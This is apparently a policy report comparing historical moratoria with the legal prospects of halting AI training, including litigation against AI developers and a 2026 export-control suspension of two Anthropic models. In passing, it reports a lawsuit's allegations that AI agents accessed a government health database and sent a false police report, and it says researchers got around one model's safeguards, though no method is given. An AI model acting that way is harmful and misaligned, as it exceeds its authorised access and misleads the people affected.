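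California's moratorium was still in force in 2025 because the United States still had no permanent site for used reactor fuel. Utilities can't provide such a site themselves, and repeal would take a vote of the legislature. But the law has rarely had many new reactors to block. It did not close existing plants, and Diablo Canyon, under construction in 1976, opened in the mid-1980s. Elsewhere in the country, where no such law applied, utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and building costs rose sharply. So for decades the law's opponents had little to gain from repealing it.

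### Biologists who stopped, and a government that stopped paying

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some of these experiments could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and others would have added DNA from animal viruses. Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but had dropped the idea when other scientists objected.

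The letter had no legal force, yet researchers appear to have complied. Few laboratories could do the work at all, and most of them depended on government grants. The proposed delay was also limited, lasting only until an international meeting could discuss the risks. At that meeting, in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, about 140 people, mostly biologists, agreed to let most of the experiments go ahead under rules that became stricter as the risk increased. For the riskier ones, researchers would need sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to bind everyone else, including companies, but none passed. From the late 1970s NIH relaxed its guidelines, as the feared accidents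 didn't happen.

The general stop lasted about seven months and ended roughly as the scientists who proposed it intended. It is an imperfect model for AI laboratories because it came before there was much of a biotechnology industry (Genentech, the best-known early company, opened in 1976), so the scientists who stopped had no investors waiting for a product. In exchange for stopping, they also got guidelines that let them resume work with official approval and made it easier for Congress not to regulate them.

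Forty years later the US government used its research grants to impose a pause on some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly. The pause had no end date and was to last until officials had a policy for judging the risks. It initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a health department committee took over review of the riskiest proposals. The committee reviewed only a few projects in the following years.

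Covid-19, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, renewed attention to gain-of-function research. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the Biden policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH issued notices in May and June, listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). But the 120 days passed without a new policy, and Reason (2025) found indications that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

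The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), agencies may not fund research that is likely to make a pathogen more harmful, help it evade vaccines or bring back an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body reviews borderline projects and may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare the policy doesn't apply to them. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy is based on the possible consequences of an experiment, whereas earlier ones relied on a list of dangerous pathogens. The 2025 suspension stays in place until agencies issue their own guidance, which they must do by mid-January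 2027.

Of the six cases, this one best supports the entrenchment view. Federal control over such research loosened in 2017 but stayed tighter than before 2014, and it now goes well beyond the original pause. The policy still has a large gap because it binds only institutions that take federal money, and the U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need a new statute. Institutions with federal grants have to report such work even when someone else pays for it, but a private laboratory with no grants can continue it. Purely computational research is also mostly exempt, even if it produces designs for new organisms, though the White House is to set up a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

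### Nuclear tests, with and without a substitute

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, after years of public alarm over radioactive fallout. They had agreed to negotiate a permanent ban, but no treaty bound them in the meantime. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*, all sides then tested "with alacrity". Fear of fallout persisted, but the pause collapsed because each government thought the other might gain from breaking it first, and because weapon designers had no other reliable way to check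 new designs.

The American moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1992 went very differently. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia wasn't testing. Congress barred tests for nine months, allowed a limited number after that, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country carried one out. President Clinton chose not to use the tests he was allowed. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which released the United States from the statutory ban. The moratorium has therefore had no statute behind it for most of the time it has lasted, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes it as voluntary. In 1996 the United States also signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it.

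Having a substitute for nuclear testing helped the moratorium last. Since 1993 the US government has used a programme called stockpile stewardship to check that its weapons still work without exploding any. The programme gave new supercomputers and experimental facilities to the weapons laboratories, which might otherwise have been the strongest lobby for testing. This fits the coalition view well, but it also fits a simpler explanation based on self-interest. The United States has carried out about half of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests to date, so if every country resumed testing, those with less data would probably learn more. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the United States may have the most to lose from renewed testing.

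The moratorium is now less secure. In late October 2025 Trump said he had told the military to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days the energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). That same week, the association notes, the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the moratorium, which it had never done before. In December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell whether or how policy would change. In February Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) judged the danger of renewed testing to be the highest in decades.

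Even a determined president would need time to resume underground nuclear tests. In *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025), the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing, estimates that this would take at least 36 months. If preparations had begun in October 2025, the first explosion would come in late 2028 at the earliest, a few months before Trump's term ends. A cruder test could come sooner. By contrast, an AI developer that kept its chips and staff could restart a training run within days of a pause ending.

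### Comparing the six

| Moratorium | Trigger | Imposed by, and legal basis | Length | Challenge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, US, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explosion | Interior Secretary, under the offshore drilling statute | 25 days, then three months after reissue | Companies won an injunction in 15 days | Lifted early; new safety rules |
| Oldest reactors, Germany, 2011 | Fukushima accident | State ministries at federal request, under the Atomic Energy Act | Three months | RWE won after almost two years | Statutory phase-out; €2.43 billion compensation |
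| New reactors, California, 1976 | Stricter ballot measure; no waste site | State legislature, by statute | Still in force in 2025 | Supreme Court upheld it in 1983 | Condition not met |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' fear of new pathogens | Scientists, with no legal force | About seven months | None in court | NIH guidelines, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function funding, US, 2014 | Accidents at federal laboratories | White House, through control of grants | Just over three years | No major court ruling | Case-by-case review |
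| Gain-of-function funding, US, 2025 | Dispute over the origin of Covid-19 | President, by executive order on grants | Since May 2025 | Missed deadline; doubts about enforcement | Standing funding ban from 2026 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Fear of fallout | Three governments, with no treaty | Almost three years | Mutual distrust | Soviet Union, then US, resumed |
| Nuclear tests, US, 1992 | End of the Cold War | Congress, later presidents by choice | Since 1992 | Calls to resume, 2025 | No explosive test reported by February 2026 |

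Courts found both emergency orders that companies challenged legally defective, but neither ruling had much effect on how long the activity stopped. In the Gulf, the government took 20 days to write a better order. In Germany, the ruling came long after parliament had settled the matter. Both halts were protected because something else could replace the order, but a president whose halt had no basis in statute could not fix that by giving better reasons. California's statute did not have this weakness and survived its challenge. The voluntary and funding moratoria avoided trouble in court, but they bound only people who agreed to them or wanted the money.

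A fixed end date is a poor guide to how long a restriction will last. The German shutdown was supposed to take three months and became permanent. The drilling halt ended before its date, but its new rules delayed drilling for months. Where the end depended on a condition, it mattered who could meet that condition. Biologists could hold their own conference, but PG&E could hardly open a national waste site. The pause that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose would end once its new regulator was ready. Developers couldn't bring that about alone, but they would have a good reason to lobby for the regulator's budget, and opponents of AI might have a reason to block it.

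The size of the industry harmed doesn't neatly explain how long the measures lasted. Germany imposed losses on four large energy companies and kept its policy, while the 2014 funding pause affected only 21 projects and still ended after three years. The five conditions from the coalition view explain the outcomes somewhat better. In the Gulf, no organised business stood to lose if drilling resumed, the industry was united, and even a senator from the President's party attacked the halt. In Germany, renewable energy firms stood to gain from the phase-out, the main parties supported it, and the energy companies disagreed about whether to sue and later received compensation. But it is easy to score the two cases this way when we already know how they ended.

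Substitutes seem to matter at least as much. Californian utilities could burn gas or buy power from other states, and American weapons laboratories could turn to simulation, an option weapon designers lacked in 1958. In an AI pause, the public would have a decent substitute in existing models, but developers would have one only if they could earn enough from those models to cover the cost of idle chips.

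Of the emergency measures, only the German shutdown became a statute, and that took less than five months. The drilling halt, the recombinant DNA moratorium and the funding pauses gave way to agency rules or guidelines, which later officials can change without a vote in Congress. The test moratorium outlasted its statute. Contrary to the reversal view, none of the six collapsed simply because the public lost interest, though the drilling halt might have if it had run for years. Securitisation theory is most useful for explaining how the accidents of 2010, 2011 and 2014 let governments act within weeks or months. It is less useful for explaining why Germany's closures became permanent while the American emergency measures were replaced by rules.

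Six cases can't establish how often moratoria last. If we counted three of them as lasting, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent, even if all six were a random sample of past moratoria. The sample isn't random, because these are famous cases, which are likely to include more long struggles and dramatic collapses than halts that officials quietly dropped after a month.

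None of these moratoria involved an industry as large or as fast-moving as AI. The government expected the Gulf moratorium to reduce spending by $1.8 billion, which is less than a single large data center can cost. A nuclear plant takes years to build, so a moratorium of a few months hardly changes what utilities can do. The first gain-of-function pause lasted three years. If a country stopped training AI models for that long while others kept up the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate, the others' largest training runs would grow 64-fold.

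## Whether courts would uphold a training halt or a licensing rule

Unlike the officials behind the drilling halt and the German reactor shutdown, an American president who halted AI training could not cite a federal statute that mentions such a power. A pause or licensing law passed by Congress would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. Even without such a law, a six-month halt could end before a court finally ruled it illegal.

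### Whether any statute allows a halt

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute gave him that power, and Congress had considered granting it five years earlier and declined. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which he wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A training halt based only on the President's constitutional powers would be doubtful at best. Developers would argue that Congress has debated AI for years and chosen not to grant the power to order one.

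The President would therefore look for a statute to rely on, but the major questions doctrine would make most statutes hard to use. The Supreme Court first named this doctrine in a majority opinion in 2022. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted that power, and broad or vague wording isn't enough. A general training pause would almost certainly count as a major question, since it would idle some of the world's most valuable companies while Congress was still debating what to do.

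Two rulings on Covid-19 show how the Court applies this to emergencies. A 1944 statute lets health officials make the rules they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states, and gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to forbid many evictions, because evicted tenants might move in with other people and spread the virus. The Court ended the moratorium in August 2021, by six votes to three. The majority thought the statute's examples dealt with disease much more directly than a ban on evictions did.

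The moratorium had by then run for almost a year. In June 2021 Justice Brett Kavanaugh had agreed that the CDC lacked the power to impose it, but he cast the deciding vote to leave it in place because it was due to expire in a month. When the CDC issued a new order, he voted against it. So a fixed end date can help a legally weak halt survive, but only until officials try to extend it.

The other ruling concerned a statute that looks more promising for an AI halt because it was written for emergencies. It lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration skip the usual consultation when workers face "grave danger". In November 2021 the agency used it to issue a rule, covering about 84 million people, that told employers with at least 100 staff to require vaccination or weekly testing. The Court blocked the rule ten weeks later because it considered Covid-19 a danger of everyday life,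 not mainly of the workplace. On the same day, it let the government require vaccination at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money. An AI restriction attached to federal contracts or grants might likewise survive where a rule for the whole industry would fail.

*Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 tariff case, matters most for presidential orders. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most of the national emergencies discussed earlier, lets a president "regulate" imports after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this power does not include tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other conservatives relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the three liberal justices relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to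 foreign affairs.

That act lets a president prohibit some transactions outright, but only those involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use it to block a sale to a foreign customer, but it is much less suited to stopping a Californian company from training its own model on its own chips. The act also protects trade in "informational materials", an exception that judges used in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Mark and Scher suggested in September 2025 that emergency-powers legislation might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. The tariff ruling five months later makes that look less likely, at least for a general pause.

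### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president more authority. It lets him put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI based its reporting duty on a different part of the act, which covers collecting information from industry.

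To halt training, the President could declare advanced chips scarce and allocate them to defence work and safety testing, leaving too few for large training runs. The War Production Board similarly used its wartime powers in 1942 to close gold mines it considered nonessential, so that miners and equipment would move to metals the military needed. But that order was meant to redirect resources, and if officials simply wanted the chips to sit idle, a judge could conclude that they were not allocating anything.

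The act also allows control of the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to defence, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Supporters of a halt can reply that the wording is broad and that judges rarely second-guess a president on defence. That argument would be stronger for a short order that reserved some computing for testing a dangerous model than for a six-month ban on all large training runs. One practical advantage of the act is that it protects a company from damages if it breaks a contract by obeying an order, so a developer would have less to fear from its customers.

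The current administration has avoided the question of its legal authority by making its vetting of new models voluntary. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are still choosing which products companies can release, without legislation or any other legal authority. If so, the arrangement lasts because no developer has sued.

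### Whether officials followed the right procedure

An agency that has the power to issue a rule can still lose in court because of how it issued the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and answer the important ones before the rule takes effect. This often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher consider such constraints the largest obstacle to AI licensing, because models improve faster than agencies can write rules.

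An agency may skip public comment if it has "good cause". An attack on a power grid would probably qualify, but the justification weakens with time. Officials who had spent four months planning a halt would struggle to explain why they had no time for public comment.

The agency must also give reasons for the rule, and a court will usually consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Developers would ask why a halt starts at 10^26 operations and not at twice that number, and whether officials considered stopping only the models that had failed a test. In the first lawsuit, they would probably cite Heim and Koessler's warning that some models above a threshold may pose little danger. Officials could answer that no one can test a model before it exists, but they would still need evidence for the number they chose. The first version of the drilling moratorium failed partly because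 the Interior Department couldn't explain why it had set the line at 500 feet.

Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. They still tend to trust agencies on technical facts. A president can avoid some of this review by giving the order himself, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 doesn't treat him as an agency. Developers could still sue the officials who enforced his order.

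### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, but courts have never settled how far that protection extends to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that the program was speech. On appeal, as Mark and Scher explain, judges distinguished the source code that people write and read from the object code that instructs a machine. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so it set no binding precedent.

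Mark and Scher conclude from this and later cases that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also expect it to protect text that people create with a model's help, but not to give the model itself speech rights. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared, at that stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

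Developers can reasonably respond that they choose what a model learns from and train it to answer in some ways and not others, much as an editor decides what to print. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated some of the choices that social media companies make about users' posts as expression.

Even if a court accepted that the First Amendment protects AI training, a compute threshold would have a good chance of surviving, because it applies regardless of what the model would say. Courts allow such rules when they serve an important public purpose and don't burden much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, which about 170 million Americans used, or see it shut down in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but gave considerable weight to Congress's worries about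 national security. A halt aimed at models that argue for particular opinions would probably fail.

Requiring a licence to release a model raises a further problem, because a rule that requires permission before speaking is a prior restraint. In 1965 the Supreme Court let states license films only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI would probably pass a similar test, because its procedures would protect developers who felt wronged. A flat six-month halt offers no such protection, because there is no licence to apply for. Whether courts would uphold it depends more on whether judges treat training as conduct rather than speech.

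Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. The usual model is the Atomic Energy Act, under which much information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it. Mark and Scher expect courts to require the government to show that publication would pose a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The government could not show this for the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Mark and Scher think university research would have the strongest protection, and company research perhaps somewhat less.

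Any halt based on compute has a gap, because researchers could keep publishing more efficient training methods. Secrecy about those methods is the remedy courts would be least willing to accept.

### Property and a fair hearing

Developers would also claim that a halt takes their property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires. Precedent mostly favours the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In 1958 it refused compensation to the owners of the closed gold mines because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines.

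Chips lose value much faster than land. Assuming, for illustration, that chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, leaving $10 billion worth idle for six months would cost the owner about $1.6 billion. But few chips would be completely idle, because the owner could keep using them to serve customers with existing models. If the owner sued and won, the court would normally award money and leave the halt in place. An order to hand over a model's weights would be closer to a seizure, and more likely to require payment.

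Due process requires the government to treat people fairly when it deprives them of liberty or property, usually by giving them notice and a chance to respond. Mark and Scher consider due process challenges a small risk for licensing, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that has only applied for a licence has a weaker due process claim than one that had its training run approved and then interrupted by officials. In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy food that its inspectors considered rotten and leave the owner to sue afterwards.

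### Anthropic against the Department of War

Courts have recently had to decide how far to trust the government's security claims about an AI company. The dispute was about government purchasing, so it is only indirect evidence of how courts would treat a training halt, which would restrict what companies may build.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. According to Judge Rita Lin's order, reprinted in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company said its model Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and when Anthropic refused, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 under two statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds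 the Anthropic Ban* reports that the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and delayed its effect for seven days. The evidence before her was awkward for the government. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by thezvi, quotes an email in which an under secretary told Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, a day after the department had formally declared the company a risk.

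The challenge to the designation under the other statute went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to suspend the designation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war.

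Both courts kept to their earlier positions. On 27 August, Lin issued a final ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment, denied the company a fair process before acting, and misread the statute. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government.

The two rulings differ partly because they apply different statutes. The statute before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which hardly describes a supplier openly enforcing its contract. The D.C. Circuit was applying a statute that covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*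 quotes her view that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being called a security threat.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it had retaliated for Anthropic's public statements, while the Washington majority thought the department had acted because contract talks failed. Because the matter was urgent, the majority accepted a hearing held after the department had acted. It also let Hegseth make a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. By contrast, the judge in the drilling case had wanted officials to consider rigs one at a time, so the ruling on an AI halt might depend heavily on which approach the judge took.

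Judges are likely to trust the government less on a training halt than on a purchasing decision. Even Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. The Washington majority noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, but a company forbidden to train its next model could show much more serious harm.

The litigation was still open in mid-November. Lin's injunction had become permanent, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in her court. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Such requests usually fail. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling,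 but its *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. A president who based a halt on two statutes would have the same advantage, because developers would have to successfully challenge both.

Supporters of AI limits have reason both to welcome the Washington ruling and to worry about it. A court that defers to the government on AI and security might uphold an order to halt training. But it might also let officials punish a developer for building safety restrictions into its model, which is how this case began.

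### Asking a court to order a pause

Some officials and campaigners have asked state judges to restrict AI development rather than wait for Congress or the President to act. Developers are usually the ones suing to block a restriction, but in these cases they are defending themselves against a halt that no legislature has voted for.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The suit's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for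 a temporary injunction, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's motion would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party while the case lasts. He also asks for limits on children's use of ChatGPT and on claims that the product is safe. Uthmeier used OpenAI's own statements as evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it can make an extremely strong case that people can control them.

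Uthmeier argues that Florida's consumer law requires him to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, and that showing he will probably win is enough. Private plaintiffs usually also have to prove irreparable harm. But the law provides for injunctions effective "throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge may doubt that a statute about misleading consumers reaches computers in other states. Most of the claims also concern harm to ChatGPT's present users, which is weak evidence for stopping models that don't exist yet.

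OpenAI paused training of its most capable models days before the motion, so it can argue that there is no urgency. Uthmeier can reply that the company is free to resume whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in mid-November that the motion was still pending. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

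On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the education fund of Phil Aroneanu's group Irreplaceable. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want an immediate ban on developing or releasing any system more capable than each company's best current model.

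California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs challenge a business practice that violates some other law or public policy. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The claim about hacking seems the strongest, because unauthorised access to a computer is already illegal, whereas no statute plainly forbids trying to build superintelligence.

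Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on incidents and on executives' statements. It alleges, for example, that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. These statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't prove that the next model will cause harm. A judge will want more than a general probability of harm before stopping five companies.

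To sue under this California law, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must also show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. This argument is credible because California's supreme court accepted a medical association's diverted staff time as a loss in 2023. Federal courts are now stricter about such claims, which is a good reason to sue in state court.

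The cost of a bond could be a bigger obstacle. A California judge who grants a preliminary injunction must normally require the plaintiff to post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. A full bond for a freeze on five of the largest AI developers could run to billions of dollars. A final injunction after trial requires no such bond, but a trial could be years away. Florida has an advantage because its courts can excuse the state from posting a bond.

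Even a sympathetic judge would find the order difficult to write. A new model may be better at mathematics and worse at biology, so "more capable" needs a definition, and somebody would have to test each model against it. Congress could give this work to an agency, but a trial judge has only a few clerks and many other cases. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in an earlier suit recalls that OpenAI responded by arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

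Bot Mutiny found that by 13 November no defendant had responded to the nonprofits and no court had ruled. A court is more likely to order something narrow, such as outside tests after a particular security failure, than to halt the whole industry. A separate suit could make voluntary restraint riskier, because it accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down.

### The same halt on three legal bases

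Suppose the government wants the six-month halt from the earlier blackout example. A new act of Congress would be by far the safest legal basis. Congress can regulate a national industry, an explicit halt would satisfy the major questions doctrine, and the TikTok ruling suggests that judges would give weight to Congress's security concerns. A court might narrow a badly drafted act, but it would probably uphold the halt itself. Passing the act while the danger is still urgent would be difficult. Even if the act survived in court, the president might not enforce it. Three days after the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, President Trump told officials not to enforce it, and he extended that instruction several times.

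An order under an existing emergency statute comes second, mainly because it could start at once. A court would probably strike it down in a final decision, but the order might stay in force for some time before then. Truman kept the steel mills for less than two months, but the eviction moratorium lasted almost a year and the first of the emergency tariffs lasted slightly more than a year. Developers could probably get a faster ruling than importers did, because the government can refund a tariff but can't restore a developer's lost lead over a rival. A reasonable guess is that a court would block such a halt within a few weeks or months. An order that covered only foreign customers or federal contractors would be more likely to survive, but it wouldn't be a general halt.

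An agency rule under existing law ranks last, though only slightly below a presidential order. If officials invited public comments as usual, they would be unlikely to finish within the six months. If they skipped the comments, they would give developers a second reason to sue and still face doubts about their authority. The workplace vaccine rule shows how quickly courts can block such a rule. At a full hearing, an agency that had gathered good evidence might do better than a president who had acted overnight, and a rule based on a statute that clearly covered its subject would do better than either.

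An act of Congress has an even greater advantage for a permanent licensing rule, because a rule meant to last for decades will have to survive a final judgment. A temporary halt with weak legal authority can expire before the courts reach one.

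## The eighteen-day suspension of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models on an untested legal theory. It withdrew the restriction eighteen days later, after negotiating with the company and before any court had ruled. The restriction is probably the closest the United States has come to a halting order for a frontier model. But it limited who could use the models, and Anthropic remained free to train new ones.

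### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending against cyberattacks.

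Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The officials feared that foreign attackers could use the model to find and exploit flaws in software. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the model had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

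Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night and kept its other models available.

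Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

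### How one letter stopped two models

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, can send one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent these letters to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but Lutnick's covered every foreign person.

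Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

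Both grounds have weaknesses. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter also shut out users in Britain and Canada. The statute requires an interagency and public notice process, and four House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He also said the department had made its own assessment of the risk.

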